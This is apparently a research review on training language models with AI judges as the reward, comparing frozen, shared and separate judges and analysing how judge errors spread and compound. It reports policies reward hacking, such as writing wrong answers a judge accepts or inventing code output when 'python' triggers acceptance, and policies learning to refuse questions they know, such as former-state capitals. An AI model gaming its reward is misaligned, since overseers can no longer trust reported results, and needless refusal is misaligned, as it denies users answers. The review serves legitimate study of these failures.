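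Premise 3, that researchers need to measure a frozen judge's errors only once, is too strong. The judge applies the same standard throughout, but its error rate also depends on which answers it sees, and training changes those. On a set of simpler integrals, Simonds and colleagues found false-positive and false-negative rates of around 10%. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, though the policy kept improving. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.

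Freezing also doesn't make a weak judge safe. Simonds and colleagues tried four judging prompts on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With three of them, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the frozen copy accepted. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by about 20%, as much as a policy trained with a program checking its answers.

There is little direct evidence that freezing alone improves the policy. Comparisons of frozen and updated copies by Stranges and Yang and by Lee, Kim and colleagues found at most a small advantage for freezing, so letting the judge change during training doesn't seem to do much harm in a short run.

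### What a different model adds

A frozen copy of the policy shares the policy's initial mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* argues that a judge without an answer key rates how plausible an answer looks, not whether it is correct. If the policy is likely to write a particular wrong answer, a copy of it will often rate that answer as plausible. Another model may rate it as less plausible, though different models can also share mistakes.

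Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared self-judging with a separate judge over three rounds of DPO. They first trained Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions and 2,000 examples of judging. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and one of three judges chose the preference pairs:

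- **The policy, by prompt.** It scored each answer when asked to, as in Yuan and colleagues' method.
- **The policy, by implicit reward.** DPO's formula implies a score for every answer, based on how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the reference model. This method needs no judging prompt.
- **A separate reward model.** Skywork-Reward-8B had learned from outside preference data and stayed fixed.

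The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length. The last row shows Zhou and colleagues' method, which combines the policy's two ways of judging.

| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, by prompt | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Policy, by implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% |
| Separate reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% |
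| Policy, both ways combined | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% |

Of the three ordinary judges, only the separate one, Skywork, produced a gain in every round. Self-judging by prompt produced almost no net gain. These results fit the case for a separate judge, but when Zhou and colleagues tested the self-judge on RewardBench, it was right on only about 50% of the pairs it could rank, which is no better than chance. Skywork may therefore have done better because it was a competent judge rather than because it was a different model.

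Its lead over the implicit reward was also small. Without the length adjustment, the implicit reward scored higher, at 11.43% against 10.68%. The implicit reward also scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, at 5.91 against 5.80.

Zhou and colleagues developed their method after finding that the policy's two ways of judging disagreed on about half of all pairs. At each training step, the policy judges a pair both ways, and the method adds a penalty for disagreement. DPO then trains only on pairs where the two verdicts match. This is a shared loop, because the policy and its judging change together. It beat the separate judge by 9 points, which counts against any claim that separation is necessary. But the gain can't be credited to sharing alone, because the method also averaged over four judging prompts and corrected for length, while the Skywork reward model was used unmodified.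 The researchers suspect that Skywork underperformed because it had never trained on answers like the policy's.

A second experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a stronger starting model. When the model was prompted to judge its own answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round, then fell to 24.01% by the third. Over those last two rounds, the unadjusted win rate kept rising, from 26.09% to 28.44%, while average answer length grew from 1,916 to 2,871. Much of the apparent progress therefore came from longer answers. The run shows a weakness of self-judging, but it had no separate judge for comparison, so it doesn't show that a separate judge would have avoided the problem.

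### Different, or just better?

A separate judge is usually also a better one, so experiments need to distinguish the effect of separation from the effect of quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained the same Qwen2.5-1.5B policy on school mathematics problems with five fixed judges, and once with the answer key as the reward. The policy started at 61% on 200 held-out problems. In the table, discrimination is the probability, measured before training, that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

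| Source of reward | Discrimination | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 44% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | 61% |
| Answer key | not applicable | 65% |

The judge most like the policy did the most damage, as premise 4 predicts. But the Llama judge, from another family, did almost as much, while a Qwen judge about the same size as the Llama one did very little. The damage depended on how well a judge could tell this policy's right answers from its wrong ones, and coming from a different model family didn't guarantee that a judge could do this well.

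None of the five judges produced a detectable gain on held-out problems, and the best only prevented a decline. But using the answer key added about 5 points in a larger test on 500 problems. Each figure averages two to four training runs, so small differences mean little.

On other tasks, the choice of judge hardly mattered. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy to answer medical and scientific questions. With a frozen copy of the policy as judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, rose from 32.2 to 44.5. With three larger judges, one of them a Llama model, it scored between 43.7 and 45.9. Across the paper's four tests, no larger judge beat the frozen copy by more than 1.8 points.

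Their judges had an easier task than Wang's, which probably explains the difference. Each question came with written criteria, and the judge only had to check whether the answer met them. Wang's judges had to decide whether a solution was correct without seeing the right answer. A different model helps more when the judge must rely on its own knowledge. The HealthBench scores also came from another language model, not from an answer key.

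*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with much stronger models. Qwen3.6-27B was trained on tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. A judge wrote criteria for each task and marked the policy's attempts against them. In one run the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in another it was the policy's own model. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, as determined by unit tests and averaged over the last three checkpoints.

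| Test | Before training | Own model as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | 69.4 | 81.1 | 85.3 |
| AppWorld, with unfamiliar apps | 49.7 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| Customer service in banking | 15.8 | 21.1 | 20.4 |

Self-judging achieved about three quarters of the gain on normal AppWorld tasks and almost all of it on tasks with unfamiliar apps. GPT-5.4's advantage was larger in reliability. The policy trained with it completed 72.8% of normal tasks on all three attempts, compared with 65.5% for the self-judged policy, and the gap was also 7 points on tasks with unfamiliar apps. On the banking tasks, the self-judged policy was more reliable (11.7% compared with 8.6%). GPT-5.4 also wrote the criteria in its run, so its lead in AppWorld may come from better criteria rather than better verdicts.

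Whether a judge reasons before giving its verdict also matters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares fixed judges that do with fixed judges that don't. Training with judges that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. With reasoning judges, quality kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Here too, another language model, gpt-oss-120b, measured quality.

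Some evidence suggests that a judge's origin matters apart from its accuracy. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how a judge's traits pass to the policy through its scores alone. When the judge came from a different model family from the policy, the average effect fell from 0.170 to 0.066 in Llama policies, but only from 0.100 to 0.084 in Qwen policies. Using a judge from another family may therefore limit how strongly the policy picks up the judge's traits, though not consistently.

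### Whether a separate judge should stay fixed

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) tested whether a separate judge works better if it keeps learning during training. Over ten rounds, more than most studies run, one copy of Qwen3-4B wrote increasingly difficult tasks, another copy learned to answer them, and a separate Skywork reward model scored the answers. In one version the judge stayed fixed, and in the other the researchers retrained it after each round.

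The two versions performed about equally for three rounds. The one with the fixed judge then levelled off, while the other kept improving through the tenth round.

| Type of task | Before training | Fixed judge | Retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With checkable answers | 44.91 | 52.72 | 54.38 |
| Open-ended | 9.58 | 16.37 | 20.81 |

The fixed judge still produced about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues explain the plateau as supporters of a shared loop would, by saying that the policy had improved beyond its judge's ability to evaluate it. The plateau would not have appeared in a comparison of only three rounds.

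The judge learned from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it, rather than from its own scores. In one kind of pair, the preferred answer came from the model trained to answer tasks, and the other came from the model trained only to write them. In the second kind, the models had assembled the preferred answer from smaller subtasks and written the other in a single attempt. This partly answers the objection to a moving standard, because the judge's preferences don't determine the direction in which the standard moves.

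The labels were far from perfect. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers, and in the first round it preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of pairs. That figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. For the other kind of pair, Claude agreed with the labels 87.9% of the time at first, but only about 66% later. The experiment is good evidence against permanently freezing a separate judge. It had no arm in which policy and judge shared weights, so it can't show that separate weights were necessary.

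Shared weights did better in experiments by Liu and colleagues, where a checker updated along with the model outperformed both a frozen checker and a separate one with 27 billion parameters. The model was being trained as a judge, so practice at its own task was also practice at checking, which is not true of most policies. The researchers also had to stop training early because the checker's scores became less accurate late in training, even though the model's verdicts on difficult cases kept improving. They chose the stopping point using 100 prompts with human-verified labels that were never used in the reward.

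## Which of the judge's errors the policy learns

Two equally accurate judges can train very different policies. Training adds up the effects of many verdicts, so errors that push the policy in unrelated directions mostly cancel, while errors that push it in the same direction accumulate.

### Twenty wrong labels out of a hundred

Suppose a judge labels 100 preference pairs, each with one better and one worse answer. The better answer is longer in 50 pairs and shorter in the other 50, so correct labels don't teach the policy to write longer answers. Suppose also that the judge gets 20 labels wrong, either at random or always in favour of the longer answer. If every pair counts equally, the net push in a given direction is the number of pairs whose labels favour that direction minus the number whose labels favour the opposite one.

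| Labels | Better answer wins | Net push towards quality | Longer answer wins | Net push towards length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 wrong, at random | 80 | 60 | about 50 | about 0 |
| 20 wrong, all favouring length | 80 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Both faulty judges are right 80% of the time and push the policy towards better answers at 60% of full strength. The biased judge also pushes the policy towards longer answers, two thirds as strongly as it pushes towards better ones.

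More data reduces the relative effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. Random errors rarely cancel exactly, so with 100 pairs they typically leave a push of about 8 towards longer or shorter answers, which is 13% of the push towards quality. With 10,000 pairs and the same error rate, they leave a push of about 80, but the push towards quality is 6,000, so the share falls to about 1%. The biased judge's push towards length grows to 4,000, which is still two thirds of the push towards quality.

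The figure of 60% follows from a general result. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), Wilson, Huang and Huang prove that if a judge reverses each yes-or-no verdict independently with probability ε, the average GRPO update is

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)\, G$$

where G is the update that correct verdicts would give. The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When the judge makes the two kinds of mistake at different rates, the factor is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the task requires.

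Random errors affect real policies less evenly than the formula suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of them, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of Qwen2.5-7B's training questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

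### What it means for errors to share a component

Wilson and colleagues tested this reasoning on rewards from a majority vote. The policy writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, and every answer that matches the most common result earns the reward, even if that result is wrong. At the start of training, the most common result from their main model, Qwen3-4B, was correct on only 34% of problems.

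Using the same 16 answers, they calculated both the update that the votes would produce and the one that an answer key would produce. They then split the first into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1 - \beta)\, G_{\text{key}} + E_{\perp}$$

The number β is the share of the correct update that is missing from the update computed from the votes. Losing this share has an effect like reducing the step size. The term E⊥ is the part of the computed update that is perpendicular to the correct direction, and only this part can teach the policy something wrong.

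Each wrong vote adds a small error to the update. If these errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows only with the square root of their number. If they have a *shared component*, meaning that each error points partly in the same direction, that component grows in proportion to their number. The correct update grows at the same rate, so a larger batch does not make the shared component smaller relative to it. In the example above, the shared component is the push towards length.

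The updates caused by the vote's errors had almost no direction in common. Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between the updates from different problems, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For correct rewards, it averaged 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. For the vote's errors, it was at most 0.0004 at the start of training, about the same as for a random reward. An average of 0.022 is enough for the common direction to dominate once a batch has about 50 problems, and these batches had 256. Across five models, the expected updates from votes and from the answer key pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

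A wrong majority vote did little harm, even on the problem where it occurred. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own contribution to the update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 of the problems compared, and the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

They also introduced errors deliberately. The table for Qwen3-1.7B gives the estimated cosine between each reward's expected update and the correct update. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

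| Reward | Answers scored wrongly | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, reversed by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, reversed by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Matching one randomly chosen answer | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| A learned reward model | not applicable | 0.98 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right. At an error rate of 20%, these errors ruined the update's direction, while random errors at the same rate left it intact. At 31%, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one. The reward model also favours certain kinds of answer on every problem, but its errors reduced the update's alignment with the correct one by only 2%, so the length rule is an extreme case rather than a typical judge.

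Although the two rewards agreed at each step, the answer key improved the model more over a whole run. After 20 steps, accuracy on the 500 test problems, measured by majority over 64 answers, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% when votes supplied the reward and to 84.5% when the answer key did. The vote's errors at different steps also tended slightly to align, which is relevant to whether errors compound over rounds. The researchers trained only one model, for 26 steps.

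Stronger evidence suggests that wrong labels harm training. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct answers in a training set with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written, then trained the same model on the altered set. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Earlier work had found much smaller losses, partly because at least 16% of its supposedly wrong labels were correct.

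Both experiments used labels that reflect the model's own mistakes, but only Zhu and Kang found such steady damage. Their labels stayed the same while the policy trained on each question three times, so it could learn each wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues collected new votes from the current policy on new problems, and they predict that voting will fail when a policy sees the same questions again. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, though no experiment has isolated its effect.

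### Errors tied to the form of an answer

A systematic error does the most damage when the policy can reliably trigger it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added faults to a program that checked sums with decimals and used its output as the reward. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B after training.

| Fault in the checker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
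| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

The policy learned to avoid false rejections. When the checker rejected all answers in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. False acceptances did more harm because the reward did not push the policy away from them. Once nearly every answer passed, the policy stopped improving.

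The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy used them in different kinds of answers. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually continued with correct working. In answers with "python", the policy wrote code and then invented its output. Egashira and colleagues tried many three-word phrases as triggers and found that they could largely predict the outcome from how often the policy already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

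The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how good the trained policy would be. When the researchers limited the near-misses that the checker accepted to numbers above the right one, or to numbers below it, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but trained a worse policy. The one-sided limit appears to have taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Random errors sometimes did harm too. With another model, OLMo3-7B, rejecting half of all right answers at random cut accuracy from 93.5% to 80.0%.

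### Errors about a kind of question

A policy can change the form of its answers but not the questions it is asked. If a judge wrongly rejects answers on some topic, the policy can avoid this only by no longer answering questions about that topic. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs that taught Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know".

An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the policy was more likely to be right than wrong. Each run trained the policy with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, and the researchers then tested it on about 750 others. The rewards came from an answer key, judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, or artificial judges whose errors the researchers chose.

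A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On the training questions, a judge was 34 percentage points more likely than other judges to accept wrong answers from the policy it had trained. On new questions the gap was 3 points, or 9% as large. The policy had mostly memorised which wrong answers earned a reward. An artificial judge that always accepted the same arbitrary 35% of wrong answers gave a similar result. After training, it accepted about 84% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of those to new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

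Correct information about individual answers also had little effect on how policies handled new questions. The researchers compared each trained policy with the untrained model, which answered every question 32 times and abstained on those where its answers disagreed most. Policies trained with the answer key, or with Sonnet as the stronger judge, chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did with this rule. The information from the key or from Sonnet corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

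A judge's errors about a kind of question spread widely. Most judges accepted too many answers to teach the policy to abstain, so the researchers raised the confidence a judge needed to accept an answer. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted about 35% of answers. Since 83% of Llama's answers were right, any judge that strict had to reject more than half of the right ones, and the result depended on which ones it rejected. The Qwen judge, for example, put the probability that Rome was the capital of the Roman Republic at 0.96, but rejected the answer because its threshold was 0.98.

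This judge, mentioned earlier, rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, which taught Llama to decline such questions. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for such a capital, but after training Llama declined 98% of 187 others whose answers it had known before. It refused only 1% of questions about the capitals of present-day countries. Llama still knew most of the capitals it withheld. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

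Strictness explains part of this loss. The researchers trained Llama with an answer key that also rejected some right answers at random, enough to make Llama abstain as often as it did with the judges. Llama then refused 50% of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those twelve. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy then refused.

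| Strictness of the copied judge | Rejected, of the twelve | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 0 | 5% | not tested |
| Accepts as many answers as the answer key | 12 | 90% | not tested |
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two or three runs, but the ranges in the first two rows don't overlap. The highest refusal rate with all twelve accepted was 13%, and the lowest with all twelve rejected was 79%. The loss didn't require an unusually strict judge.

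Llama also exaggerated the difference its judges made between former and present-day states. A judge from the OLMo family rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama policy trained on its judgements refused 89% and 5%, respectively. In the strictest setting, Llama came close to refusing all former-state capitals, including most of those that its own judge would have accepted. Qwen exaggerated less. It usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected, but still refused 31% to 58% of those that its judge would have accepted.

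The usual measures didn't reveal the loss. Out of every 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answer to, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with equally strict random rejections. But the judges had concentrated the refusals on certain topics, which included capitals and which country a place is in. Of the country questions that Llama had reliably answered correctly, it refused 83% after training with a judge, 42% after random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

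A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because judges from several model families made the same errors. With the same strictness, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies refused to answer 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

In this task, random rejections of right answers all push the policy towards abstaining rather than cancelling out, because each one lowers the average reward for answering while "I don't know" always earns half a point. On one set of questions, the answer key itself marked 37% to 39% of right answers as wrong, and these errors were spread over all topics. Four of the six Qwen runs trained with that key ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to everything.

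Yue and Vance put the different errors on one scale, dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions.

| Error | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting arbitrary wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepting wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| A strict judge's rejections of right answers | 17–27% |
| Accepting wrong answers that all judges accept | 26% |
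| Accepting long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting right answers on chosen types of question | 77–87% |

The judge's errors spread when they depend on a feature that the policy can recognise in a new question or in its own answer. This fits the account of shared components, because the policy can apply a rule such as "abstain on former states" to every question about a former state, while a memorised wrong answer applies to only one question.

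These findings come from short factual answers and training with a penalty that kept the policy close to the original model. Without that penalty, between 22% and 94% of answers to new questions changed. The researchers also tried to set up a test on open-ended requests, but the judges' errors there didn't concentrate on particular topics, so it remains unclear whether the findings hold for longer writing.

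### The policy's own vote

If little of a judge's knowledge transfers to new questions, this task may not require a judge. Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, they used the shared answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

Policies trained on this vote scored 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained on the answer key across both models and three sets of questions, a difference within the margin of error. When they knew the capital of a former state, they refused to give it only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the time. The vote came from the untrained model and never changed, so this result supports using labels from a frozen copy of the model, but not from a judge that changes as the policy trains.

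The method still needs a few human labels. On one set of questions Qwen was overconfident, and its most common answer was right half the time only when 29 of its 32 answers agreed. With the threshold set at 20 matching answers, the policy scored 3.4 points below one trained on the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold takes a sample of questions with known answers. A more knowledgeable judge also still helped, since policies trained with Sonnet as judge scored 2 points higher on average than those trained on the vote.

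Fixed votes did worse in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, votes from the original model produced 63% of the correct update and votes from the current policy produced 98%, although the two sets of votes were about equally accurate. Yue and Vance's policies changed much less, and about 95% of their right answers on new questions matched the answers they had given before training. A fixed vote probably works for longer when training has more effect on whether the policy answers than on which answer it gives.

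### What to measure in a judge

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across four automatic checkers. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on forms it was supposed to handle. Language-model judges also have uneven weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes a reward model whose susceptibility was below 15% for some types of bias and 55% for another, although its accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same tests stayed between 73% and 85%.

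A more useful test reports false acceptances and false rejections separately, for each kind of question and each kind of answer. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest also checking how often the policy's answers already have a feature that the judge favours, and whether answers with that feature tend to be right.

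Some of this is possible without labels. Yue and Vance suggest taking the answers on which the untrained model almost always agrees with itself and counting how many the judge rejects on each topic. Llama was right on 92% of such answers, so if the judge rejects many on one topic, it is probably rejecting correct answers. With strict judges, this count gave a rough ranking of the topics that Llama later refused, but with judges as lenient as the answer key, it had almost no predictive value.

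Neither the count nor the training record can be used to find wrong answers that the judge accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a judge that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The rewards, updates and probabilities are the same no matter which of the accepted answers are wrong. To find the errors, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers against an outside source.

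The categories also need to be narrow enough to reveal the problem. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident, correct answers to capital questions, the lowest share of the ten types the researchers compared, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. A report on capital questions as a whole would therefore have looked reassuring. A random sample would probably have missed the problem too, since a sample of 100 of the 750 training questions would include, on average, fewer than two of the twelve that decided the outcome.

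## Whether judge errors grow from round to round

A policy that has learned one of its judge's errors starts the next round with that error in its answers. If the policy is also the judge, the error can affect the scores too, and it could grow with every round. A short calculation shows how this would happen and why a fixed judge behaves differently.

### Two answers over five rounds

Suppose the policy answers a question in one of two ways, one good and one flawed. In each round, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(h × reward), where h is the step size, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting policy maximizes average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the policy that began the round. A weaker penalty means a larger h. DPO and many reinforcement learning methods optimize the same objective.

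The calculation is simplest in log-odds:

$$L = \ln \frac{p_{\text{flawed}}}{p_{\text{good}}}$$

L is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when the flawed one is more likely. A flawed share of 60% gives an L of 0.41, and a share of 40% gives −0.41. Each round changes L by h times the difference between the two rewards.

With a fixed judge, that difference is a constant b, which is positive if the judge prefers the flawed answer. Each round adds hb to L.

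For the shared loop, suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. The difference between the rewards is then L itself, so one round changes L to

$$L + hL = (1 + h)L$$

A fixed judge's error adds the same amount every round, while the shared loop's error compounds. The table shows the flawed answer's share over five rounds with h = 0.5. The frozen copy keeps the first policy's preference throughout. The separate judges have preferences of the same strength, so only the direction differs.

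| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared loop | 60% | 65% | 71% | 80% | 89% | 96% |
| Shared loop | 40% | 35% | 29% | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Frozen copy | 60% | 65% | 69% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Frozen copy | 40% | 35% | 31% | 27% | 23% | 19% |
| Separate judge that prefers the good answer | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Separate judge that prefers the flawed answer | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% |

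The shared loop multiplies L by 1.5 each round, or by about 7.6 over five rounds. This multiplier makes the loop learn quickly but also entrenches its errors. If the policy starts out slightly more likely to give the good answer, the loop reduces the flawed answer's probability to almost zero, while the frozen copy leaves it at 19%. If the policy starts out slightly more likely to give the flawed answer, the loop makes that answer nearly certain just as quickly.

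Multiplying L by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so in the shared loop the less likely answer can never become the more likely one. The same is true with a frozen copy. Only a judge that disagrees with the policy can reverse the policy's preference, and a separate judge that is wrong can reverse a correct preference.

After one round, the shared loop and the frozen copy give identical results, and after two they differ by only 2 points. This may partly explain why Stranges and Yang, and Lee, Kim and colleagues, found so little difference between frozen and updated copies in short runs.

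The table assumes that the penalty measures distance from the latest policy, but researchers can measure it from the first model instead. Under a fixed judge, L then equals its starting value plus hb after every round. The frozen copy would raise the flawed share from 60% to 65% in the first round and then hold it there. Measuring from the first model stops the drift, but it also stops the improvement when the judge is right. In the shared loop, L would level off at its starting value divided by 1 − h, which is a flawed share of 69% here. If h were 1 or more, L would still grow without limit.

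This illustration does not model a real training run. It has one question, two answers and no sampling error, and it treats the policy's tendency to write an answer as its judgement of that answer. A judge that writes out a score, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, may give a low score to an answer that it often writes.

A small change to the reward shows why that matters. Suppose the judge shares the policy's preference but also has some independent knowledge that favours the good answer, so the difference between the rewards is L − 0.5. The tipping point is now a flawed share of 62%, below which the loop corrects errors and above which it reinforces them. Over five rounds, a flawed share of 60% falls to 45%, while one of 65% rises to 80%.

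### What a proof of self-rewarding establishes

The reward in the shared-loop calculation comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They set out to explain why self-rewarding models improve steadily instead of collapsing. In their analysis, the reward for answer y to prompt x in round t is

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

and the penalty measures distance from the current policy, as in the table.

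Their main quantity is the *policy condition number*, which is high when the policy is unsure of its own answers:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here y* is the policy's most likely answer, and the average is over prompts. If that answer has a probability of 50% on every prompt, κ is 2. κ is much larger for long answers, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word in a 100-word answer has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and κ is more than 37,000.

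Fu and colleagues first prove that one round can fail if the starting model is too unsure. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new policy gives its favourite answer a probability of 50% or less is at least roughly the square root of κ₀/n, where n is the number of answer pairs and κ₀ is the first model's condition number. They then prove an upper limit on S_T, the share of prompts on which the policy after T rounds gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

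$$S_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right], \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

When δ is small, S_T counts the prompts on which the final policy has yet to become nearly certain of its answer. The number γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most probable answer and the second most probable, and c is the lowest probability that any policy in the sequence gives its most probable answer to any prompt. Both terms in the brackets fall at least as fast as 1/√n, so collecting four times as many pairs per round at least halves the limit. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The researchers conclude that a poor starting model matters less with each round, and they describe this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

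The theorem doesn't support that last claim, because it concerns the policy's confidence in its answers, not whether they are correct. In the paper, the "optimal response" is the policy's own most likely answer. The reward doesn't depend on correctness, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit any external preference. A policy that converged on a wrong answer to every prompt would still satisfy the theorem. If each update is exact, training makes the model confident in whichever answer it rated most likely at the start, even if only by a small margin.

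The claim about fading is also weaker than it looks, because repeating the rounds can at most halve the limit. The definition of c includes the first model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term in the brackets can't be larger than the first. The theorem also requires the penalty weight β to be no more than about 1/√n. In the paper's training loss, h is 1/β, so with 10,000 pairs h would be around 100 or more, compared with 0.5 in the table. The paper's stated objective instead uses β as h itself, but the proof fits the loss better.

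### Training on votes and confidence

Several methods reward a policy for agreeing with itself or for being confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), by He, Zuo and colleagues, compares five of them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally checks answers against a key, and the unsupervised kind replaces the key with a signal that needs no labels.

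One of the five is majority voting, which Wilson and colleagues also used. In the analysis by He and colleagues, one full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, against all others combined, by exp(h). The log-odds therefore rise steadily by h per round rather than compounding, but the policy's own votes still determine which answer is reinforced. They prove that if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes some progress, the policy converges on the first model's majority answer, whether or not it is right.

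They checked this on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 answers to each at every step. The majority answer to each problem had 7% to 15% of the probability at the start and 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps. No problem's majority answer changed during training.

Training on one problem at a time usually strengthened the answer that the policy already preferred. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 problems, with confidence as the reward. In 22 cases, training increased the policy's confidence in its original answer. In the other three, the policy's answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

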